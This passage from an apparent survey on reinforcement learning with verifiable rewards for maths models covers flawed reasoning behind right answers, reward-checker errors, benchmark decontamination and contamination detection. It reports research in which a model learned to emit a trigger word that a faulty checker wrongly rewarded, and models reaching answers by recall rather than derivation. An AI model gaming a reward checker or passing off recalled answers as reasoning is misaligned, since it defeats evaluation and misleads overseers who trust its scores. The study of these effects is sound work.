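| Honest attempt that goes wrong | 60% | 2% | −0.78 |

Invalid reasoning has an average advantage of −0.51, as the theorem predicts. But training reinforces one kind of invalid reasoning, jumping to a remembered answer, nearly as much as the valid derivation. Both become more common as failed attempts become rarer, so the share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning, about 26% at the start, need not fall much.

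### Counting only right answers with valid reasoning

Wen and colleagues were responding to Yue and colleagues (2025), who measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer in k attempts. Models trained by RLVR usually scored higher than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

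The alternative explanation is that many of the base model's late successes are luck. To test this, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, a verified form of pass@k in which an attempt counts only if the answer is right and the reasoning is valid. With n sampled responses, of which r qualify, the estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. Suppose a model gives four right answers in 16 responses and only one of them has valid reasoning. Its pass@4 is 73%, but its CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

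One response that the stricter measure excludes came from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The problem, from AIME 2024, was to find the greatest number less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which by itself would give 960. It then placed a point of the curve at (a/2, a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal, although a corner of the square would be at (a/√8, a/√8). This second mistake halved the result to 480, the right answer. That may be coincidence, or the model may have remembered 480, since the contest took place before the model's release.

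The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on problems with whole-number answers. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of thought three times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k as k rose, as Yue and colleagues had found. However, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024, on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which the base model could not have memorised.

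The advantage was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 because the base model could find valid solutions given enough attempts, either by solving the problems or by recalling the solutions. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, training brought no improvement. A second comparison started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses. Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt success rate on the two AIME contests, but at large k there was no clear gap between the models before and after training, even by CoT-Pass@K. Answer-only training apparently extended what a base model could do on hard problems, but added less to a model that had learned to reason from a stronger one.

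Mang and colleagues applied a similar measure to their own model. After answer-only training, its verified pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 26.7%, 31.2 points below its standard score. The standard score kept rising with more attempts, while the verified score levelled off at around 64 attempts.

These two results are compatible. One applies the same strict measure to a model before and after training, and the other applies a strict and a lenient measure to a trained model. Training can increase the number of valid solutions and still leave a model that reaches many answers only through flawed reasoning.

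Verified scores at large k also depend heavily on the judge, because one wrongly accepted response is enough to count a problem as solved. Gemini accepted 8 of the 152 responses from the answer-only model that annotators had found flawed, or about 5%. If its errors were independent, it would have a 93% chance of accepting at least one of 50 right answers with flawed reasoning. The true gap could therefore be larger than 31 points. But Gemini also rejected 16% of the sound responses, which could make a solved problem count as unsolved if it had only one or two sound responses.

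Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by reporting results under three rules, requiring one, most or all of the three verdicts to be favourable. They also checked by hand some of the problems on which the base model had a few right answers but none with valid reasoning. Requiring three favourable verdicts helps less than it would with independent judges, since one model asked three times may repeat the same mistake.

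### What changes during training

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and tracked the model's reasoning over 400 steps. Valid reasoning became more common among right answers from early in training, and on AIME 2024 the share of responses with both a right answer and valid reasoning rose noticeably within 20 steps. But on the training problems that the model eventually answered correctly almost every time, the median share of right answers with valid reasoning was only about 70%. Further training could not correct the remaining 30%, because groups in which every answer is right produce no update.

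Responses with flawed reasoning can still be useful for training. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on responses from different stages of training. Responses from later stages produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in every response used. Either the errors were often minor or the responses had improved in ways that a yes-or-no verdict does not show.

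Ding and colleagues found less improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. Flawed reasoning was rarer on problems that a model answered correctly more often, so this share should have fallen if training simply made every problem easier.

The researchers argue that unreliable patterns persist because they receive the same reward as sound reasoning, as in the example where recall and derivation receive nearly the same advantage. Changes in the set of solved problems may also contribute. As training progresses, the model begins to get right answers on harder problems, and many of these early answers rest on flawed reasoning. They could replace the flawed answers that disappear from easier problems. Following the same problems throughout training would separate the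 two explanations.

To test how flawed positives affect training, Ding and colleagues trained the model again, giving flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended significantly higher. They concluded that flawed positives help the model learn early in training but hinder it later.

GRPO's arithmetic shows why the timing could matter. Suppose that early in training only one of eight rollouts reaches the right answer, and its reasoning is flawed. Answer-only rewards give it an advantage of +2.65, so the model at least learns something about that problem. If the rollout counts as wrong, all eight rewards are equal and the model gets no update from them. Suppose a later group contains four valid solutions, two flawed ones with right answers and two wrong answers. Answer-only rewards give all six right answers an advantage of +0.58.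 Counting the flawed ones as wrong gives the valid solutions +1 and the other four −1, so the model learns to prefer valid reasoning.

The experiment supports this account, but the model in training may also have learned some mathematics from the verdicts of the judge, Qwen3-32B, which was much larger. A control that penalised the same number of right answers at random would show whether selecting the flawed ones matters, but it would not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the judge's knowledge. Ding and colleagues then developed a milder penalty that lets flawed positives earn reinforcement at first and discourages them later.

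### Random errors and errors that a model can learn to trigger

The survey by Gupta and Joshi offers another way to think about these results, if a rewarded flawed positive counts as an error by the checker. The survey's authors summarise a checker's errors with the quantity

J = 1 − (rate of wrongly accepted responses) − (rate of wrongly rejected responses)

A checker that accepts 10% of bad responses and rejects 20% of good ones has J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. When "good" means valid reasoning, the two error rates are β and 1 − α, so J equals α − β, the gap in the theorem by Wen and colleagues. If errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether the response is good, theory predicts that lowering J mostly slows learning, as long as J stays positive.

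Models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. This is weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems, because the same model can complete many MATH-500 problems from memory and related Qwen models improve even with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Random errors can also lower the final score when training has a fixed length or penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point.

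A checker's errors are more dangerous when they depend on something the model can produce. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly accepted responses that contained a trigger. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to produce it and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training.

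By that standard, flawed positives are not simply random errors. On a memorised problem, jumping to the remembered answer reliably earns the reward, and the model may already do this before training. Unlike the "python" trigger, this shortcut earns the reward only when the answer is right, so it cannot make accuracy on the training problems collapse. A general habit, such as extending a pattern from three cases without proof, could spread more widely than a remembered answer because it works on many problems rather than one.

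A checker can also reward bad work without teaching the model to produce more of it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this in programming, where the reward usually depends on whether a program passes a set of tests. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem. In five pairs of 400-step runs, Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 problems, using either the original tests or the additional ones as the reward.

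The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on problems outside the training set, models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on the additional tests. The 95% upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang set in advance as acceptable. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests did not grow detectably. An audit found that just under half of these programs were wrong, while most of the rest failed because of defects in the additional tests or similar problems.

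In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the additional tests, so all the positive advantage went to these programs. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so Zhang concludes that the weak original tests mainly selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests.

That pattern resembles the constant share of flawed reasoning behind right answers that Ding and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhang's experiment is also a cleaner comparison because only the tests differed. Two other small models showed a similar pattern in where unearned rewards occurred. The experiment does not rule out harm to larger models or in much longer training. An exploratory analysis suggested a loss of 1.6 points on new problems with weak tests, but five problems accounted for 60% of that loss.

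The same comparison in mathematics would also have to measure whether the reasoning on new problems is valid. Additional tests can reveal that a program is wrong, but a flawed derivation that reaches the correct answer, 480, would pass any test of that answer. Held-out accuracy could therefore stay unchanged even if training had made unsound reasoning more common.

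## Removing benchmark problems from training data

Decontamination means finding benchmark problems in the training data and removing them before training starts. Developers need a rule for deciding when a training problem is a copy of a benchmark problem. A rule that requires a close match in wording misses reworded copies, but loosening it also removes different problems that look similar.

### How programs decide that two problems match

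The table shows how three methods handle four copies of an invented benchmark problem: "A box holds 5 red balls and 7 blue balls. Ana draws two balls at random without replacement. What is the probability that both are red?" The answer is 5/33. The last row shows how the methods handle a different problem, with the answer 1/13. The entries for embedding similarity are expectations, not measurements.

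| Training problem | Exact match | Benchmark's eight-word sequences that it contains | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words with different spacing and capitals | Yes | 19 of 19 | Very high |
| The last sentence begins "Find the probability" | No | 11 of 19 | Very high |
| "Five of the twelve marbles in a bag are red and the rest are blue. Ana takes out two together. How likely is she to get two reds?" | No | 0 of 19 | High |
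| A French translation | No | 0 of 19 | High if the embedding model handles French |
| 4 red balls and 9 blue balls, otherwise the same words | No | 11 of 19 | Very high |

Exact matching checks whether a training problem has the same text as a benchmark problem, ignoring differences in spacing, capitals and typesetting code. It almost never flags the wrong problem, but it misses a copy that merely replaces "What is" with "Find".

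N-gram overlap counts the sequences of n consecutive words that two texts share. The benchmark problem has 26 words, which make 19 eight-word sequences. Rewording the question leaves the problem the same but breaks eight of these sequences. Changing the two numbers makes it a different problem and also breaks eight. Both versions share 11 of the 19 sequences with the original, a score of 58%, so no threshold can separate them. The paraphrase and the translation share no eight-word sequences with the original.

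MinHash estimates a similar quantity, the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. For the problem with new numbers, it is 11/27, or 0.41. A program assigns each sequence a random number and finds the smallest number assigned to a sequence in each text. Each of the 27 sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two texts have the same minimum only if that sequence appears in both, so the minimums match with probability 11/27. With 128 sets of random numbers, the share of matches is typically within about 0.04 of the true value. MinHash saves time on large collections but has the same weaknesses as n-gram overlap. The reworded copy scores 0.42, and the paraphrase and the translation score 0.

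Embedding similarity can find paraphrases. A neural network converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a program compares two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. But the problem with 4 red and 9 blue balls is also close in meaning to the original, so a similarity threshold low enough to flag the marble version will probably flag that problem too.

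A language model can instead read both problems and judge whether they are the same. It should identify the marbles and French versions as copies, and a version with new numbers as a different problem. But each pair requires a separate call to the model, and large collections produce billions of pairs. Developers therefore use the faster methods to select candidate pairs for the model to judge, so it cannot catch copies that those methods miss.

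### An audit of sixteen training sets

Xin tested these methods in October 2026 on sixteen open RLVR mathematics datasets with 1.67 million items in total. The six benchmarks, which together contain 1,949 problems, were MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC 2023 and the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026. An existing matching program had found 21,796 candidate pairs.

Two reviewers labelled 594 of these pairs without seeing the similarity scores, the dataset's name or each other's labels. They distinguished copies and leaked solutions from problems that used the same template with new numbers, and from problems that were only related. They agreed on 89.4% of pairs, and a third review settled the rest. Xin used 448 pairs for calibration and held out the other 146 for testing. The test pairs came from three datasets that were not used in calibration, and they involved different benchmark questions.

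The reviewers also examined a second sample of 80 training items, this time checking every candidate match for each item. A training problem can resemble one benchmark problem and be a copy of another, so a single false match does not prove that removing the problem was a mistake. Xin counted a removal as wrong only if none of the item's matches was real.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real overlaps, excluding pairs the reviewers could not settle. Recall is the share of real overlaps the rule flagged. The n-gram rule includes exact matches, and each similarity rule also flags everything the n-gram rule does.

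| Rule | Precision, held-out | Recall, held-out | Wrong removals in the item sample | Items removed from all sixteen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | None removed | 82 |
| N-gram overlap or MinHash | 70% | 30% | 1 of 4 | 1,021 |
| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 52 of 59 | 16,067 |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 3 of 7 | 2,720 |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1 of 5 | 1,491 |
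| Adjudication by a language model | 98% | 98% | 0 of 6, one unsettled | 1,314 |

Exact matching found only 7% of the real overlaps. A similarity threshold of 0.80 found nearly all of them, but most of the problems it removed were legitimate. The adjudication rule did well at both finding overlaps and keeping legitimate problems. It removes a training problem that exactly matches a benchmark problem, or when a language model judged that the two were the same or that one covered the other. If the model had not judged the pair, the rule removes the training problem when the text overlap is very high, or when the similarity is at least 0.95 and the final answers are the same.

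Xin's recall figures cover only candidates that the matching program had already found. A copy with little shared wording and a similarity below 0.80 never entered the sample, so missing it did not lower any rule's score. The 0.80 rule's 99% recall was also almost guaranteed, because 0.80 was the cut-off for becoming a candidate by similarity. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the rules catch heavily rewritten problems. In a 2023 study that Xin cites, Yang and colleagues showed that string matching misses paraphrases and translations. Their detector, which used a language model, found previously unknown overlap in several widely used pretraining datasets.

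Before looking at the labels, Xin had decided to recommend the lowest similarity threshold with a precision of at least 90% on the calibration pairs, counting unsettled pairs as errors. The best threshold reached only 21%. The n-gram rule contributed to this failure. It had a precision of 18% on its own on the same pairs, and every similarity rule included its false alarms. At a threshold of 0.98, the similarity condition added no further false alarms. A high similarity threshold without the n-gram condition might have done much better, but Xin did not test one.

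Adjudication also missed the 90% target on the calibration pairs, scoring 81%, although it reached 94% on the held-out pairs. Six removals are too few to show that it rarely discards good problems, because a rule that was wrong in a third of its removals would still have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes in six.

Wrong removals may do less harm than the figure of 52 in 59 suggests. The 0.80 rule removed less than 1% of the collection, which a developer worried mainly about leaks could easily do without. The errors matter more for measuring contamination, because reporting all 16,067 items as leaked would probably overstate the problem about tenfold.

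Whether problems with new numbers are harmless is also debatable. A model that practises on a problem with 4 red and 9 blue balls learns the method for one with 5 red and 7 blue. Training is meant to do this for textbook exercises, but if the hard part of an olympiad problem is finding the method, such practice would defeat much of the purpose of the test. Under Xin's labels, both cases count as legitimate training data.

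### How a leaked problem spreads between datasets

Training datasets share many of their problems. Xin audited 1.67 million items and found only 1.2 million distinct texts. Huang and colleagues used a method called ATLAS, published in May 2026, to trace where shared problems come from.

ATLAS first computed a short fingerprint of each problem's text and looked it up in older datasets, in order of release. For problems without an exact match, it used embedding similarity, and people checked the proposed matches. The researchers then looked for missing sources and repeated the process until less than 1% of the problems had no known origin.

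The two largest of the 20 original sources, a collection of Chinese school exercises and a collection of olympiad problems, supplied 44% of the total. Most of the datasets were filtered, rewritten or merged versions of earlier ones, and few added much new material.

A dataset that draws on older ones also copies the benchmark problems that leaked into them. DeepScaleR, a training set of about 40,000 problems, includes a MATH-500 problem that it took from Omni-MATH, itself a benchmark. Because these datasets share sources, a developer who combines several for variety may collect the same leaked problem several times, giving the model more chances to practise on it.

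Leaked problems are harder to find when they have been rewritten. One early dataset, Eurus-2-RL-Data, contains many multiple-choice questions rewritten as open questions, and later datasets inherited the new versions. Huang and colleagues suspect that their count of leaks is too low, because they saw many rewritten multiple-choice questions at around 80% similarity, below their cut-off of 90%. In Xin's study, however, most of the items that a 0.80 threshold removed were different problems. The two studies used different embedding models, so their thresholds are not directly comparable, but a high similarity score alone does not establish a leak in either study.

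A dataset can also become contaminated after its release, when a new benchmark reuses an old problem. DeepMath-103K was advertised as decontaminated, but it contains a problem about 1,997 real numbers that later appeared in BeyondAIME with the same answer, 189,548. The dataset's makers could not have filtered against BeyondAIME, which did not yet exist, so anyone who uses the dataset has to check it again for each new benchmark.

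Another of the paper's examples shows that comparing answers does not always help. A problem in the training set Big-Math describes a game on nine cells that ends with the number 2ⁿ and asks for the greatest possible number of moves. The answer is a formula:

2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, 8)] − 1

IMO-AnswerBench, a later benchmark, uses the same problem but adds a story about a genie and sets n to 40. Its answer is 200,293,447, the value of the training problem's formula at n = 40. A program that compares the two answers would not match the formula to the number, so it would keep the training problem even though its formula gives the benchmark answer.

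A developer who traces a problem to its origin can remove all the versions derived from it together. Tracing takes a lot of manual work, however, and some older sources are no longer available.

### How one laboratory filters its data

Anthropic described its own procedure in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card. Three automatic filters scan the training documents:

- The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. It suits multiple-choice tests, whose questions often circulate as long lists.
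- The second removes documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark. It suits tests with longer texts.
- The third removes documents that contain a canary string, an arbitrary sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files to mark them as unsuitable for training.

Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks. They confirmed that contamination was low for many of the benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam.

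The filters still missed the AIME material that Anthropic found after the model gave 237 as its boxed answer. The company says that differences in formatting can cause its filters to miss a document.

Each filter can miss such material. A web page that discusses one AIME problem does not contain five question-and-answer pairs, so the first filter does not remove it. The second is sensitive to small edits, because one changed word can break twenty sequences. In a 60-word problem, counting words as tokens, changing the 20th and 40th words breaks 40 of the 41 sequences. A page with only the official solution may share no long sequence with the question.

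A canary string works only if it is copied along with the problem. Someone who copies a question from a benchmark file into a forum post will usually leave out the string, and contest problems that students discuss online never had one. Anthropic recommends adding canaries to both benchmarks and models' responses to benchmark problems. This would help filter out model-written answers if the people who publish them include the canaries.

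Anthropic's 2026 system cards add little to this procedure. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 refers back to the earlier description. Anthropic also reports in that card that the model scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, and warns that contamination may have inflated the score.

The April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a new filter that removes training samples whose images match those in a benchmark. Anthropic still found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, in its pretraining data. It also omitted its results on MMMU-Pro, another test with images, because much of the test's material appears in textbooks and on homework sites and the company could not tell how much this affected the score.

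The cards for Claude Opus 5, from July, and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, have no section on decontamination. Both cards mention data cleaning in general terms, so Anthropic may still filter out benchmark problems. For mathematics, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on problems from June and July 2026, after the model's knowledge cut-off in May. Such problems may not be new to later models. Mythos 5.1 has a cut-off in June, and Anthropic could not rule out that its training data included some of the papers behind the June problems.

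### What cleaning the reinforcement-learning data leaves behind

Removing a problem from the reinforcement-learning set stops the model from practising on it at that stage, but does not erase what the model learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, had memorised much of MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues gives some idea of how much removing leaked problems changes the results. They trained two Qwen3 base models on two datasets, with and without the leaked problems. The average scores cover seven mathematical benchmarks, excluding MATH-500.

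| Model and dataset | Average with leaks | Average without | MATH-500 with leaks | MATH-500 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, DeepScaleR | 14.1% | 14.7% | 58.7% | 58.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, DAPO-Math | 14.6% | 15.0% | 59.7% | 58.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, DeepScaleR | 24.4% | 26.1% | 73.0% | 75.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, DAPO-Math | 29.4% | 29.6% | 79.4% | 77.7% |

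Average scores rose slightly after the leaked problems were removed, and the researchers suggest that those problems were noisy or hard to learn from. But most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers do not report repeating the runs. The table does show that leaked problems in the reinforcement-learning set were not raising these scores. This would be expected if the models had already memorised whatever they were going to memorise, but also if the leaked problems were too few to affect the scores.

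Benchmark filters do even less to prevent a model from recalling answers during training, because they only search for problems that appear in a test. Xin's adjudication rule kept more than 99.9% of the items, and the model may have seen any of them, along with their answers, in pretraining.

To prevent recall during training, a developer would have to compare the training problems with the much larger pretraining data. Developers who start from someone else's open model usually don't have that data. They can still drop problems that the base model completes from the opening words, but this misses problems that appeared in the pretraining data only in paraphrase. Training on problems written after the pretraining cutoff is safer, but there are far fewer of those than the million or more in the public datasets.

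## Detecting contamination in a trained model and testing on new problems

Auditors without access to the training data can check the trained model for signs that particular problems were in that data, or test it on problems that could not have been.

Most methods for detecting contamination measure likelihood, which is how probable a text is under the model. Text from the training data should be unusually probable. Researchers test these detectors on problems they know to be contaminated or clean and report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random contaminated problem scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

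### Why reinforcement learning leaves a weak trace

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict given texts. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training lowers

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

Training a model to predict a text raises that text's probability, so texts from the training data tend to have a low loss, which a detector can measure. RLVR instead changes the probability of the model's own rollouts, based on the reward each rollout earned as a whole. It does not directly raise the probability of the problem's text or of a published solution.

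Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, tested whether the loss on reference solutions could separate problems included in a training set from held-out ones. They chose 128 MATH-500 problems that Qwen2-7B solved in some attempts but not all, put 64 in the training set and held out the other 64.

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Supervised, one pass | 0.661 |
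| Supervised, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched to two passes | 0.494 |

Reinforcement learning changed the loss by about the same amount for both groups, so a detector that compares their losses cannot distinguish them.

The model's accuracy still changed after training. Before reinforcement learning, it solved the 64 training problems in 14.1% of attempts and the held-out problems in 13.2%. Afterwards, the figures were 17.0% and 8.8%. The 95% interval for the gap after training runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points, and the gap widened mostly because accuracy fell on the held-out problems. The results are therefore weak evidence that practice inflated the score, but better evidence that a likelihood test can miss such practice.

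A larger test seems to contradict this result. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 detectors on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best detector averaged only 0.68 across all kinds of data, but on mathematics problems from the RLVR stage, the eight most effective averaged 0.90 for GSM8K and 0.74 for MATH. OLMo 2's developers had also used GSM8K problems in mid-training, where the model learns by predicting text, so the detectors may have been responding to that earlier exposure.

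### Asking the model for a second solution

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, looked for a trace that rewards would leave. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's responses to a few paths that have earned rewards, and they expected this narrowing to be strongest on the training problems. Their method, Self-Critique, has three steps:

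1. The model solves the problem, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. The model receives the problem again, together with its first solution and an instruction to produce a different one.
3. A program calculates the entropy at each token, which is high when the model is unsure what to write next, and compares the two sequences of entropies.

Zeros are added to the end of the shorter sequence so that both have the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sequences multiplied by the shorter original length divided by the longer. If the cosine similarity is 0.8 and the responses have 600 and 800 tokens, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A high score suggests contamination, because the model repeated its approach when instructed to use a different one.

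To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark called RL-MIA. They added half of the 2024 AIME and half of the 2025 AIME to a large set of training problems, ran reinforcement learning, and tried to tell the added problems from the rest. They did the same with two kinds of synthetic logic puzzle, which could not have been in the models' pretraining data. Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 for perplexity, a likelihood measure.

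An AUROC of 0.70 is far too low for an auditor to accuse a developer over a single problem, since a clean problem would outscore a contaminated one 30% of the time. Each AIME result also compares only 15 contaminated problems with 15 clean ones, so the AUROC of a detector that guessed at random would have a standard error of about 0.11. The 0.72 that Self-Critique scored with Qwen on each contest is therefore only about two standard errors above chance.

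Exposure in pretraining can also make contamination during reinforcement learning harder to detect. When Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test set to the reinforcement-learning data of a small Qwen model, Self-Critique worked much better on the problems that showed the least sign of having been in the pretraining data. Well-known benchmarks, which auditors most want to check, are the most likely to have been in pretraining data.

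Self-Critique did no better than chance in tests by Shi and colleagues, averaging 0.47 across four OLMo 2 models. These tests differed from the original ones because some of the data came from a stage of preference training that does not use verifiable rewards.

### Detectors before and after reinforcement learning

Contamination can also enter during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors can still find it after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data and half of the questions in each of six benchmarks, using solutions from a stronger reasoning model. They then trained the model further with GRPO on clean problems. Before and after the GRPO training, they tested whether ten detectors could distinguish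 the half of each benchmark used in fine-tuning from the other half.

| Detector | AUROC before GRPO | AUROC after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, which requires knowledge of the kind of data used in training | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Three simpler likelihood methods, averaged | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Five of the ten detectors scored 0.56 or below before GRPO. After a longer run of 156 steps, the three simpler likelihood methods were also close to chance. The model had become more confident in its responses to both halves, so the probabilities of those responses were harder to tell apart.

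The model still benefited from the contamination after GRPO. It averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that used clean data in both stages. The researchers report a larger inflation of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with one that had no reinforcement learning, so their figure includes some legitimate gain.

A near-chance result from a contamination test on a released reasoning model is therefore not evidence of clean training, because ordinary reinforcement learning can weaken the signal even if the developer hid nothing. An auditor would learn more from a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning, and more still from the training data.

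The same study found little benefit from contamination in the reinforcement-learning stage alone. A model trained on the benchmark questions only in that stage averaged 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for the clean model. The training was short, so a longer run might have had more effect.

### Reading the model's internal representations

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, looked inside the model instead of at its output. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation. LaRA generates questions similar to the one under test, removes key information from all of them, and takes three measurements at every layer:

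- **Representation shift** is how far the representation moves when the key information disappears, relative to the similar questions.
- **Directional collapse** is how closely the direction of that movement matches the average direction for the similar questions.
- **Representation stability** is how much the representation varies between paraphrases of the incomplete question, again relative to the similar questions.

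The researchers expected a model to react strongly when information was missing from a memorised question and only a little when the question was paraphrased. They expressed each measurement as a deviation from its typical value on clean problems, reversed the sign of the third, and averaged over all measurements and layers.

LaRA was tested on three open models trained by reinforcement learning. For each model, the test compared 30 problems from the model's training set with the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, which served as clean examples.

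| Method | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | LIMR | Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Min-K%, which uses only the least probable tokens | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Gwak and colleagues describe LaRA as consistently better than output-based methods, but on Eurus both Self-Critique and perplexity beat it. Its clearest gain was on LIMR, where it caught 46% of the contaminated problems, compared with 13% for perplexity, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean problems. But 5% of the 30 clean problems is only one or two, so a single unusual problem could change that result considerably.

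A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the contaminated and clean problems came from different sources. Min-K% scored 0.26 on LIMR, about three standard errors below chance, which means it usually rated the AIME problems as more familiar than the problems the model had trained on. Memorisation would have the opposite effect, so the two sets probably differ in wording or difficulty, and LaRA may partly be detecting that difference. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched sets can change a detector's AUROC by up to 0.42 in either direction. Held-out problems from the same source, which RL-MIA uses, would make a fairer test.

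LaRA also requires the model's hidden representations, so an auditor who can reach a closed model only through a paid interface cannot use it.

### Competitions held after training

A test written after a model's training data ends removes the need to check for contamination. *MathArena* (2025) used this approach with mathematics competitions. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, but the best models also achieved impressive results on contests newer than they were.

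*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports later results from the same project. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME (30 problems) and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (33 problems). It scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems and requires full proofs. On the 2025 USAMO, the best model released before the contest had scored just under 5%. GPT-5.5 came out after all three 2026 contests, so the dates alone do not rule out contamination.

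The USAMO also tests whether a model can justify its answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MathArena's final-answer competitions but 47.0% on the 2026 USAMO. Some of the difference may arise because the model can reach a right answer without a complete argument, but the USAMO also has different problems from the other competitions, and very few of them.

New contests can also test whether reinforcement learning has improved a model on problems it has not memorised. *Seirênes* (2026), which proposes training on problems with added distractions, reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 5.3% to 17.8% on the 30-problem 2026 AIME. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 31.9% to 39.4% on the Harvard-MIT tournament. Both models came out before the contests, so they could not have memorised the problems in pretraining. These gains don't show how often the models earned rewards during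 training by recalling answers.

### Why an older contest can give a higher score

A lower score on a new contest doesn't necessarily mean that a model memorised answers to the old ones. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with training data up to July 2024. The model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 11 of the 30 from 2025 (36.7%).

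Most of this 22-point gap came from unfinished reasoning. The model reached a conclusion on 62.0% of the older problems and was right on 90.3% of those. It reached a conclusion on 11 problems from the 2025 contest and got all of them right. The paper infers that the new problems were harder or less like the training data.

The paper concludes that memorised answers had only a small effect. When the model did not finish its reasoning, it still gave the right answer on 6.6% of the older problems but on none of the 19 from 2025. Such answers contributed about 2.5 points to the score of 58.5%. The difference could be due to chance, since a model with a true rate of 6.6% would get none of 19 right about 27% of the time. But memorisation could have had a larger effect than the paper concludes, because a model that has memorised a problem or its solution may finish its reasoning more often.

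*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared many models on the same contest, which removes differences in difficulty between contests. It used 90 models and the equation

logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the contest, otherwise 0)

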